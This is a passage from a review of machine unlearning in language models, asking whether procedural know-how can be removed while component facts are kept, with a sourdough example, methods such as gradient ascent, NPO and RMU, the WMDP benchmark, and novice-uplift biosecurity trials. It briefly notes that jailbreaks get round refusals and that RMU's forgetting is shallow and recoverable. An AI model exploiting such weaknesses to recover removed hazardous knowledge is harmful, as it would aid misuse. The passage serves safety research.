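# Removing procedural know-how from language models while preserving component facts

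## Unlearning in language models: the basics

Machine unlearning means trying to make a trained model lose selected knowledge or abilities without retraining it from scratch. Computer scientists took it up in the 2010s so that companies could remove a person's data from a model on request. They now also apply it to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, hoping to remove knowledge that would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. Most of this work targets single facts, particular documents or whole topics.

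Some harmful abilities fit none of those targets. A procedure is an ordered set of steps, with their conditions and quantities, that reaches a goal, and every fact it relies on can be harmless on its own. Baking bread is a harmless example. Yeast gives off gas as it feeds on sugar, salt slows the yeast down, and a hot oven sets the dough. Brewers, biology students and cooks use these component facts for other things. If bread were dangerous, a developer would want a model that still answers questions about yeast, salt and ovens but has lost the procedural know-how, the ability to write a working recipe, adapt it to a different flour or work out why a loaf failed to rise.

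Nobody knows to what extent current methods can remove procedural know-how while preserving the component facts. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model may reassemble a removed technique from the benign knowledge left behind. Removing that knowledge too would hurt everyone who uses it legitimately.

### What training leaves in the weights

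A language model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. During training the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training algorithm checks how much probability went to the token that really came next, then nudges the weights in the direction that would have raised it. For a text $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ and weights $\theta$, the quantity to reduce is the loss

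$$\ell(x;\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ means all the tokens before position $t$. The loss is small when the model finds the text predictable. Reducing it step by step over a huge body of text is called gradient descent.

A model learns to finish a sentence about yeast because thousands of documents on bread, beer and biology pushed many of the same weights in similar directions. The model uses those weights for other text as well, so there is no separate record of a fact to look up and delete. The model also learns more than the documents contain. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) separates training, which fits the weights to a finite dataset, from learning, which makes the model do well on new examples of the same kind. For example, a model that has seen enough recipes can write one that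 appears nowhere in its data.

The cleanest way to remove unwanted knowledge from a model is to take the documents containing it out of the training data $D$ and retrain from scratch. The forget set, $D_f$, holds examples of what the model should lose. The retain set, $D_r$, holds examples of what it should keep, and in the standard case it is the rest of $D$. Running the training algorithm $A$ on $D_r$ alone produces the reference model. An unlearning algorithm $U$ is meant to change the already trained model so that it approximates the reference model, with a fraction of the compute needed for retraining.

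Researchers have made "something like" exact. In a definition that Triantafillou and colleagues take from earlier work on data deletion, unlearning succeeds to within $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for every set $R$ of possible weights,

$$\Pr[A(D_r) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[U(A(D), D_f, D) \in R] + \delta,$$

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities swapped. The definition speaks of probabilities because two training runs with different random seeds end in slightly different weights. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, unlearning and retraining yield any given model equally often, and someone who inspected the weights could not tell which had taken place. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, reserve the name exact unlearning for this case and add that agreement on a finite list of prompts does not establish it.

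Retraining a large model for every deletion takes far too much computation. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) calculated that their method needed about 3.5 million times less computation than retraining, even for a modest model of 2.7 billion weights. An older compromise, SISA training, splits the data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each, so a deletion requires retraining only the affected sub-models. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge it rarely practical for modern language models because a developer has to plan for it before training and store many extra copies. Retraining is even harder for outside auditors, who usually have no access to the training data, as Qiu, Tan and colleagues note in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025). For most deployed models, therefore,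 the reference model has never been trained.

A model retrained without the forget set is also an awkward standard, because it may still have the knowledge the developer wants removed. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a dataset of shapes in which the forget set contains two circles and a star. A model retrained without them still classifies the circles correctly, because many other circles remain in the training data, and fails only on the rare star. They call reversing the effect of particular examples "untraining" and would reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole behaviour that the examples illustrate. The right comparison for unlearning in this sense is a model trained without any instance of the behaviour, including those outside the forget set, though in practice nobody may be able to list them all.

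The distinction matters a great deal for procedures. A model trained on everything except bread recipes might still work out how to make a passable loaf from texts on yeast and ovens. An unlearned model that bakes just as well would then meet the strict definition. A privacy officer might accept that result, but it would not satisfy someone trying to remove a dangerous procedure.

### Gradient ascent and its repairs

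Since retraining is out of reach, most methods start from the finished model and train it a little further on a new objective. Xu and colleagues give the general form, here in slightly simplified notation:

$$J(\theta) = \lambda_f\, L_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda_r\, L_r(\theta; D_r) + \gamma\, \Omega(\theta, \theta_0).$$

The forgetting loss $L_f$ is low when the model has lost the target, and the retention loss $L_r$ is low when it still does well on what it should keep. The optional third term penalises movement away from the original weights $\theta_0$. The developer sets the trade-off between forgetting and damage by choosing the multipliers $\lambda_f$, $\lambda_r$ and $\gamma$. Methods differ mainly in their choice of $L_f$.

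Gradient ascent makes the simplest choice. It runs training backwards on the forget set:

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\big[\ell(x;\theta)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the examples. Minimising the negative of the ordinary loss raises that loss, so the model assigns less and less probability to the unwanted text. Jang and colleagues, who described themselves as the first to unlearn specific token sequences in language models, used this method to protect private text. They counted a text as forgotten once the model could reproduce it no better than text it had never seen. On their largest model, unlearning 32 passages cut next-token accuracy on those passages from 93.4% to 31.0%, while average accuracy on nine general benchmarks fell only from 52.3% to 51.9%. The smallest model fared much worse, and its score on dialogue tasks fell from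 9.4 to 2.6. Trying to unlearn 128 passages at once damaged models of every size, but unlearning them in four successive batches mostly avoided the harm.

Gradient ascent is unstable because it raises a loss that has no upper limit, whereas ordinary training lowers a loss that cannot fall below zero. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) showed that gradient ascent keeps changing the weights at nearly full strength even after the model has stopped predicting the target. The model's general ability then drops quickly towards zero and its output turns to gibberish, which the paper calls catastrophic collapse. Stopping early helps, but the right moment varies from case to case.

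An obvious repair is to keep training on good data at the same time. Gradient difference adds the ordinary loss on the retain set:

$$L_{\text{GD}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\big[\ell(x;\theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\big[\ell(x;\theta)\big].$$

Each update pushes the model away from the forget set and pulls it back towards the retain set. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built on invented author biographies, found that this method beat plain gradient ascent but was still weak. Accuracy fell sharply on both the forget and retain biographies. It fell less on real authors and hardly at all on general world facts, so the damage was greater for knowledge closer to the target. Part of the reason is that the forget term still has no limit, so the retain term has to keep counteracting it throughout training.

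Negative preference optimization (NPO) deals with that force directly. Zhang and colleagues started from direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers so that it favours the better one. They threw away the better answers and treated every item in the forget set as a rejected one. For a prompt $x$ with unwanted answer $y$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\,\right)\right].$$

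The fraction compares the probability of the unwanted answer now with its probability under the original model. (Confusingly, preference-training papers call that original model the "reference model".) As the fraction shrinks, the loss levels off at zero, so there is a floor. The effect is easiest to see in the size of the updates. NPO moves the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent but multiplies each example's push by

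$$W = \frac{2\,p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta}}{p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta} + p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)^{\beta}}.$$

At the start, the two probabilities are equal and $W$ is 1, exactly as in gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, $W$ falls to about 0.18 by the time the unwanted answer is ten times less likely, and it keeps falling after that. Each example therefore drops out of the calculation as the model forgets it. $\beta$ controls how soon this happens. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $W$ stays close to 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

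Zhang and colleagues also proved, for a simple logistic model whose forget examples overlap little, that the weights move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. In their experiments on the invented biographies, NPO with a retention loss was the only method that made the model convincingly forget a tenth of the authors while keeping most of its general ability. They were somewhat surprised that a moderate retention loss also improved forgetting. They suspect that the retention loss preserves the general form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts, so the model responds roughly as if it had never seen those authors. Slower collapse is an improvement, but these tests give little evidence about unlearning procedures, since their targets were separate facts about separate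 people.

### From privacy to hazardous knowledge

Legal concerns drove the early work on unlearning. European data protection rules give people a right to have their data erased, which is hard to reconcile with a model that has memorised someone's address. Copyright was a second motive. Safety researchers took up the technique because the usual safeguards leave the knowledge in the model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) set out the reasoning in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get round the refusal. Developers can also filter dangerous documents out of the training data, but a user who is allowed to train the model further can put the information back. If the provider instead removes the knowledge just before putting the model into service, users can't extract it even with a successful jailbreak. Li,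 Pan and colleagues had in mind models that people use through a provider's interface, and suggested that approved users such as virologists could have access to the full version.

The idea spread quickly into policy. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) lists unlearning as a possible way to remove abilities that would help people make weapons. It says the removed behaviour should not return under extraction attacks, in foreign languages or after small amounts of further training, and acknowledges that methods often fall short of this. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out that some of these proposals assume a developer can single out a dual-use topic, such as synthetic biology, for removal.

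Unlearning for safety is a different task from unlearning for privacy. A person making a privacy request can often point to the exact records to remove, whereas a safety team has only samples of the harmful material and needs the model to forget related material the team never listed. Barez and colleagues accordingly consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning and controlling capabilities much harder.

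Safety researchers also lacked a public test, so Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions based on threat models of how an attacker might proceed, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions deliberately leave out the most sensitive material and cover its precursors, components and closely related topics, on the theory that a model without this surrounding knowledge will also lack the most dangerous knowledge.

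Each WMDP question has four options, so unlearning methods aim for a score of 25%, the result of guessing. A score far below 25% would be a bad sign, because a model must retain some trace of the right answers to avoid them reliably. Researchers usually also run MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general academic subjects, to check that the model has kept its general abilities. WMDP tests knowledge of component facts, and Li and colleagues concede that a model with a high score may be unable to combine them into a sequence of steps.

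With the benchmark came a new algorithm, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). The methods above all work on the model's output. RMU works on its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next while processing text. Write $h_\theta(t)$ for the activations at one chosen layer when the model reads token $t$, and $|x|$ for the number of tokens in a text. The two losses are

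$$L_f = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \big\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u \big\rVert^2\right], \qquad L_r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \big\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_{\theta_0}(t) \big\rVert^2\right],$$

and RMU minimises $L_f + \alpha L_r$. Here $u$ is a random direction that stays fixed throughout, $c$ is a number that sets how far to push along it, and $\alpha$ weights retention against forgetting. When the model reads hazardous text, the forgetting loss drags its activations towards a large, meaningless vector that later layers struggle to process. When it reads ordinary text, the retention loss holds the activations where they were in the original model. Only three layers change.

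The first results, from 2024, looked strong by the standards of the time. The table gives Li and colleagues' scores for Zephyr-7B, then one of the better open models of its size, after they applied RMU for biology and cybersecurity. They left out chemistry because they doubted the benefit would justify the harm to general ability.

| Test | Before RMU (%) | After RMU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.2 |
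| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 25.9 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 | 49.0 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 |

Three earlier unlearning methods did worse than RMU on the same model, each taking between 7 and 17 points off the overall MMLU score and leaving more of the hazardous knowledge in place. However, a later LessWrong analysis, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, traced most of RMU's effect to "junk" in the activations. Clearing the junk brought back a significant part of the lost knowledge, though not all.

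RMU reduced the model's score in virology, a general academic subject, to the level of guessing. The average over all subjects fell by only one point, so anyone who checked only the average would have missed the loss. The choice of retain set probably contributed. Li and colleagues had collected ordinary biology and computing texts to use as retain sets, but RMU worked better with unrelated Wikipedia articles, because training on texts too close to the target restored the unwanted knowledge. Unrelated articles, however, contain nothing that would help the algorithm separate hazardous virology from the virology a nursing student learns. The model largely lost component facts, which a developer trying to remove a procedure would want to keep.

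## What a procedure is, apart from the facts it uses

A developer who wants a model to forget how to make bread but still know about yeast has to decide what counts as know-how and what counts as fact. Philosophers have argued about a closely related question since the 1940s, and psychologists later built computer simulations of how people turn facts into skills. They disagree about whether know-how is separate from factual knowledge, which affects what an unlearning method could remove.

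### Knowing that and knowing how

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew the distinction in a 1945 lecture. *Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1946) argues against the idea that acting intelligently always means considering some truth first and then acting on it. In one of its examples, a strong chess player tells a weak one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The weak player memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly because he doesn't notice which maxim fits the position, or notices but can't see how to apply it.

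Ryle argued that know-how "cannot be built up by accumulation of pieces of knowledge-that", so telling the weak player which maxim applies when would not be enough. He borrowed a puzzle from Lewis Carroll, in which a pupil understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher tells the pupil that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this as another premise but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. Adding a further truth that links the longer list of premises to the conclusion doesn't help either, and neither would any later addition of the same kind.

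If Ryle was right, removing know-how while keeping the facts is at least a coherent aim, since the weak chess player knows all the maxims but lacks the skill. But Ryle also thought that a person doesn't properly have a fact unless he can use it. He called merely holding knowledge "museum-possession" and being able to use it "workshop-possession". Someone who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley, but can't use it to work out how far away a village along the road is, has the fact only in the museum sense. Careless unlearning could leave a model in the same condition, able to state that yeast gives off carbon dioxide but unable to explain why a sealed bottle of home-brewed beer burst. A test made up only of recitation questions wouldn't detect this.

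Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argued that know-how is a kind of knowledge-that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, their case rests largely on grammar. "Mary knows how to make pasta" has the same form as "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper". Knowing where to find a newspaper means knowing a true answer to the question of where she could find one. By the same reasoning, Mary knows how to make pasta if, for some way $w$, she knows that $w$ is a way she could make pasta.

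The usual objection is that this makes know-how too easy to get. A swimming instructor can point at a swimmer and truthfully tell a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner then knows a true answer to the question of how to swim, but still can't swim. Stanley and Williamson reply that the beginner must also grasp the answer under a "practical mode of presentation", a way of thinking about the method that is tied to carrying it out. Critics find this obscure, and Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that it cannot solve the problem. Carlotta Pavese has tried to make the idea more concrete by comparing it to a computer program. On her account, people represent a task practically when they break it down into operations they can already perform.

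The swimming objection is much weaker when applied to a model that only writes text, because the model doesn't have to bake. If it knows that mixing, raising, shaping and baking a dough in a certain way produces a loaf, it can write that down for someone who will. On Stanley and Williamson's view, a recipe is then propositional knowledge like any other, and a developer could in principle remove it without removing the facts about yeast. In the pasta example, however, Mary needs only one recipe to count as knowing how to make pasta, so a developer who wants to remove the know-how has to remove every working method the model has.

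Psychologists have some evidence that people store the two kinds of knowledge differently. After brain surgery, a patient known as HM could no longer form new memories of facts or events, but over ten trials he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. The encyclopedia also reports the objection that someone had to tell HM the task at the start of each trial, so his skill still depended on a fact supplied from outside. HM gained a skill without retaining new facts, whereas unlearning has to remove a skill from a model while leaving the facts in place.

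### Facts compiled into rules

The psychologist John R. Anderson proposed a theory, ACT, of how facts turn into skill. In this theory, a person holds facts in declarative memory and skills as production rules of the form "if this is the goal and these conditions hold, then do this". Beginners look up an instruction stored as a fact, interpret it with general-purpose rules and act on it, slowly and with mistakes. With practice they build new rules specific to the task. Anderson called this knowledge compilation, and *Production Compilation* (Taatgen and Lee, 2003) describes its two parts. Proceduralization puts a fact inside a rule, so the person no longer has to look it up. Composition merges several consecutive rules into one.

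Anderson (1985), in *Skill Acquisition*, describes a student learning the programming language LISP. She had to write a function that returns the first item in a list, which she did slowly by copying the pattern of a temperature-conversion function in her textbook. A computer simulation of her work then compiled two new rules, one for laying out a function definition and one for filling in the function's input. With those rules, it solved the next, harder problem much faster. Students improved similarly between the first problem and the second. Their median number of layout errors fell from two to zero, and their median time to type the layout fell from 237 seconds to 96.

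Anderson later abandoned knowledge compilation. Taatgen and Lee say that it lacked empirical support and gave the simulations too many chances to learn faulty rules, some of which trapped them in endless loops. Its successor, production compilation, merges two rules at a time and keeps the results small. Taatgen and Lee illustrate it with a simulated air traffic control task. The beginner has memorised that landing a plane requires attending to an area called Hold Level 1, and that Hold Level 1 is at the bottom left of the screen. General rules retrieve these facts in turn and then move the eyes. Practice merges the general rules and the two facts into one rule: if you have to land a plane, move your eyes to the bottom left of the screen.

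The new rule contains both facts, so the controller no longer needs to retrieve either. If the controller forgot where Hold Level 1 was, the compiled rule would still send their eyes to the right corner. Deleting facts therefore need not delete a skill built from them. Deleting the compiled rule instead would leave both facts and the general rules in place, and the controller could compile it again with a little practice. Anderson (1996), in *ACT*, calls the two kinds of knowledge "intimately connected" because the conditions and actions of every production rule are defined in terms of declarative structures. His theory therefore allows a skill to be lost while the facts remain, but gives little reason to expect the loss to last. The theory is about human minds, so only experiments on language models can show whether their weights contain anything comparable.

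### A working definition for text models

Ryle pointed out that giving good advice and acting well are different abilities, and that a chef's excellence lies in cooking rather than in citing recipes. A text model can only give advice, so its know-how has to show in the instructions it writes, and the reader has to supply any hands-on skill.

Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) give a fitting definition of a procedure in *How2Everything*: a "goal-conditioned sequence of actions". They study the kind that a model describes in words. They used a language model to extract procedures with a clear goal and ordered steps from 980,000 web tutorials on 14 topics. They then removed procedures with fewer than five steps or more than fifteen, along with pure calculations and lists whose order didn't matter. This left 351,162 procedures, each with a specific goal, a list of any resources needed and reference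 steps. To test a model, they give it the goal, the resources and the number of steps, and ask for one short sentence per step.

The model's answer fails if it contains a critical failure. This can be an omission, an unnecessary action, a contradiction, severe vagueness or any other departure from the reference steps, provided it is bad enough to prevent the goal or make the instructions unusable. A different route that would also work is not supposed to count as a failure. In one example, a model explained how to sell a share in a jointly owned flat but skipped the 30 days that the co-owners have to make an offer. In another, its recipe for glazed nuts included the right ingredients but left out the cooking times and was vague about the heat. For a set $D$ of tasks, the score is the proportion of answers without a critical failure:

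$$\text{Score}(D) = \frac{\text{number of answers in } D \text{ with no critical failure}}{|D|}.$$

People have trouble agreeing on these failures. In early pilots, many annotators marked any difference from the reference as critical, or overlooked plain mistakes because the text read smoothly. Their agreement was only 0.273 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chang and colleagues rewrote the training materials and selected three annotators through a short test. On 200 examples, these three reached 0.593 on whether a procedure contained any critical failure, but only 0.307 on where the first one occurred.

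The majority verdict of the three annotators then served as the standard for automated judges. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched it 83.0% of the time. How2Judge, a much smaller open model that Chang and colleagues trained on GPT-5's judgements, matched it 80.5% of the time. Agreement between each annotator and the others was only slightly higher, at between 84.7% and 88.5%.

A judge that disagrees with people on one procedure in five can still rank models over the benchmark's 7,000 tasks, but it gives much weaker evidence that a model has lost one particular procedure. Chang and colleagues also excluded from the 200 examples any procedures that need specialist knowledge. A safety team would mostly care about these procedures, and the agreement figures may not apply to them.

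One of their experiments resembles Ryle's chess lesson. They trained two models further on a set of how-to documents, showing them some documents as many as ten times, and then tested them on the procedures in those documents. The smaller model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, fell from 10.4 on documents it had not seen in this extra training to 1.4 on those it had seen ten times. Its score for writing working procedures was 14.0 on the unseen group and at most 17.3 on the others. The larger model's score rose from 33.3 to at most 39.4. Nearly memorising the text added little to the models' ability to write steps that work. If the reverse also holds, an unlearning method that only makes certain documents improbable could leave most of the know-how intact.

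The scoring covers writing a procedure from scratch, but not adapting or repairing an existing one. It also gives a single verdict on the whole answer. In *Procedural Memory for Language Agents*, Leung, Shen and Ye (2026) give a more detailed list of what knowing a procedure involves: breaking the task down, knowing what each step depends on, ordering the steps and recognising when to stop. They point out that a model may know what a diamond pickaxe is in the video game Minecraft and still produce an invalid plan, such as smelting diamonds instead of mining them.

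### Sourdough in five questions

Sourdough bread rises with the help of a starter, a mixture of flour and water in which wild yeasts and bacteria grow. The baker mixes some starter with more flour, water and salt, leaves the dough to rise for several hours, shapes it, lets it rise again and bakes it in a very hot oven. The table divides this knowledge into five parts, with one question to test each.

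| Part | Question | Good answer | After ideal unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component fact | What gas does yeast give off as it ferments sugar? | Carbon dioxide | The same |
| Choice of steps | I have flour, water, salt and an active starter. What do I have to do to get a loaf? | Mix, let rise, shape, let rise again, bake | Changes: a necessary step is missing or wrong |
| Order | Do I shape the loaf before or after the long first rise? | After | Changes: no better than a guess |
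| Quantities and conditions | How much water, starter and salt go with 500 g of flour, and how long is the first rise at 24 °C? | About 350 g, 100 g and 10 g; five or six hours, until the dough has clearly grown | Changes: the figures would not make a good loaf |
| Correction of errors | My loaf is dense and gummy. The kitchen was at 17 °C and the first rise took four hours. What should I change? | Let the dough rise for longer, or somewhere warmer | Changes: the advice does not fix the problem |

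The standard for the last column is a model trained without any instance of the behaviour, as in the broader sense of unlearning described above. Such a model has been trained on text about yeast, beer and ovens but none about making bread. It would probably attempt the request rather than refuse, and the attempt would usually contain a critical failure. A model that refuses whenever a prompt contains the word "sourdough" also gives changed answers, but its refusals don't show whether the know-how has gone. The question about order has only two possible answers, so a model without the know-how would be right half the time by chance, and a tester would need many such questions.

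Correction is the least clear-cut row. The model should keep the component fact that yeast works more slowly in the cold. Someone who had never baked could infer from that fact and the 17 °C kitchen that the dough needs a longer rise, so a correct answer wouldn't prove that the know-how had survived. If the question didn't mention the temperature or the time, a good answer would have to recognize that a dense, gummy loaf often comes from too short a rise and include questions about both, which is much closer to what an experienced baker can do.

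Unlearning can also remove too much. If a model can no longer put the steps of any task in order, whether making yoghurt or changing a bicycle tyre, it has lost a general skill it was supposed to keep.

### Where the definition strains

Some procedures have only one step, such as putting dough in the fridge to keep it until tomorrow. This procedure has no order of steps to remove, and it contains hardly anything beyond the fact that cold slows yeast down, which brewers and biologists also use. Chang and colleagues avoid the problem by discarding anything with fewer than five steps. Stanley and Williamson could still distinguish "cold slows yeast" from "chilling is a way to keep dough", but any competent model that knows the first will immediately infer the second, so in practice a developer has to remove the fact or leave the procedure in place.

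Other facts are themselves instructions, such as "use salt at about 2% of the flour's weight". Ryle thought people naturally express the principles of a practice as commands, which are neither true nor false, so nobody can affirm or deny a recipe by Mrs Beeton, the Victorian cookery writer. But a few extra words turn the command into a statement: "Bakers use salt at about 2% of the flour's weight." It therefore makes more sense to decide what to remove by considering the information's other uses than by its grammar. The salt figure applies to most kinds of bread and helps a dietitian estimate how much salt people eat, so it counts as a component fact if sourdough is the only target. The rising time for one particular dough has almost no other use, so it belongs to the procedure. A complete recipe also belongs to the procedure, even if it is written as a single factual sentence. Many cases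 in between will require judgement.

The most troublesome procedures are those that follow obviously from their facts. A model that knows hot water draws flavour out of tea leaves and ice cools drinks can work out how to make iced tea without ever having seen a recipe. It would do as well as a model that had seen one, so there is no separate know-how to remove. A developer could stop the model from answering only by removing the facts or its general ability to plan, both of which were supposed to stay. More procedures become obvious in this way as models get better at reasoning.

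Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Cognitive Analysis*, provide some indirect evidence on how often the facts are enough. They tested 32 models on 13 sets of questions in mathematics, common sense and academic subjects. GPT-4 first split the reasoning behind each answer into declarative hints, which were separate facts needed for the question, and procedural hints, which gave a step-by-step strategy without those facts. The models then answered with one kind of hint, with both or with neither. If $e_o$ is the error rate without hints and $e_p$ the error rate with procedural hints, the benefit is

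$$\text{score}_p = \frac{e_o - e_p}{e_o},$$

the share of errors that the hints eliminated. The score for declarative hints works in the same way. The formula can't give more than 1, but the published averages run as high as 7.69. They must be on some multiplied scale, so the table below is useful only for comparison.

| Question set | Procedural hints | Declarative hints |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (elementary arithmetic) | 5.14 | 2.15 |
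| MultiArith (elementary arithmetic) | 5.15 | 3.70 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 1.17 | −0.06 |
| ARC-Challenge (common sense) | 0.47 | 3.00 |
| MMLU, science and engineering subjects | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| MATH, level 3 (high school mathematics) | 1.33 | 4.52 |

Procedural hints helped more than declarative hints on only three of the 13 sets, the first three in the table. Declarative hints helped more on the other ten (the paper's text counts nine), although the gap was tiny for science and engineering. Facts were therefore more useful to the models than a plan on most of these tests, but many of the questions mainly test recall and require little planning. The plan helped more on elementary arithmetic problems, which usually state the relevant facts in the question. Those problems are closer to the situation of a model that has kept its facts about yeast and ovens but lost the recipe.

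Li, Lin and colleagues also found it hard to separate the two kinds of hint. A list of facts in the right order can reveal the procedure, so they added irrelevant facts and shuffled the list. Even choosing the relevant facts is part of solving the problem. The hints were also in the prompt, so the results show how models use information they are given, not whether facts and procedures are separate in the weights. Larger models made better use of both kinds of hint, and the improvement was greater for facts. Li, Lin and colleagues tested early models, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and suspect that these were too weak to follow a plan for a hard mathematics problem. A stronger model might make better use of the plan, or might not need it.

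## Whether misuse risk lies in procedures

Removing know-how while keeping the facts is worthwhile only if the danger lies mainly in the know-how. That is true only if facts alone don't get a would-be attacker very far and a text model can supply much of what is missing. There is fairly good evidence that facts are not enough, but less evidence that a text model can supply the missing know-how. Most of the evidence about what models can supply comes from biology, where researchers have watched novices attempt real tasks with and without a model.

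### What developers test

Early concern about chatbots and biological weapons focused on access to information. In a classroom exercise at MIT, chatbots took less than an hour to suggest candidate pandemic pathogens and ways of acquiring them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), describes later controlled studies that found little benefit over an internet connection. An OpenAI study of 100 people found at most a mild gain in accuracy from GPT-4, which was not statistically significant. The research institute RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without a language model. These results are roughly what one would expect if facts, which anyone can look up, were not the bottleneck, but they could also mean that the models of the time were not very good.

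Developers now test for know-how directly. The four biological and chemical tests listed in OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.5 Instant all concern laboratory protocols, troubleshooting or tacit knowledge (what people learn through practice and seldom write down). One of them, TroubleshootingBench, tests whether a model can find and fix real errors in protocols written by experts. Developers also still test for facts. For example, OpenAI gave another model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, closed-ended questions about biology relevant to misuse.

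The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has 322 questions on fundamental, tacit and visual knowledge, focused on why experiments go wrong. It leaves out overtly hazardous material. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model in the test's published results scored 43.8%, against 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own specialities.

Most questions in these tests are like asking why the sourdough loaf is dense. A model could answer them well and still be unable to write a complete working recipe. Written tests also leave out tacit knowledge that nobody has managed to put into words, such as skills that experienced people can show only with their hands. The tests therefore measure only what those people can explain but rarely publish.

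### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of hands-on work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 access to language models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks and up to 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks, including accurate pipetting and growing cells, that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

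Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, which was the main measure, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). It became significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%, when Hong and colleagues counted only participants who had attended nearly every session. The model group also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

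These results do not rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the tasks were much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A large effect is unlikely, but a modest one is quite plausible.

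An earlier pilot study points in the same direction but is far too small to be conclusive. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT o1. Three of the five with the model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four with the model had finished, compared with either two or three without it (the paper's figures are inconsistent). Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which would have made any difference between the groups harder to detect.

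Romero-Severson and colleagues say that skill, rather than knowledge, is often the main barrier in biology. That idea was the reason for their study, which had only ten participants, too few to confirm it. The larger trial gives the idea more support, since nearly everyone failed to reach the goal despite unlimited access to online facts, textbooks and videos. But adding a language model, which could write out steps on request, didn't noticeably increase the number of people who reached it.

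### Novices at the computer

Models helped far more when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, who had programming experience, worked either with or without models on longer coding and design tasks, usually one task each. The table shows some of the average scores.

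| Task | Internet only (%) | With models (%) | Experts without models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 |
| A coding task on DNA design | 16.7 | 77.8 | – |
| Long-Form Virology (key paper supplied) | 58.2 | 53.4 | – |

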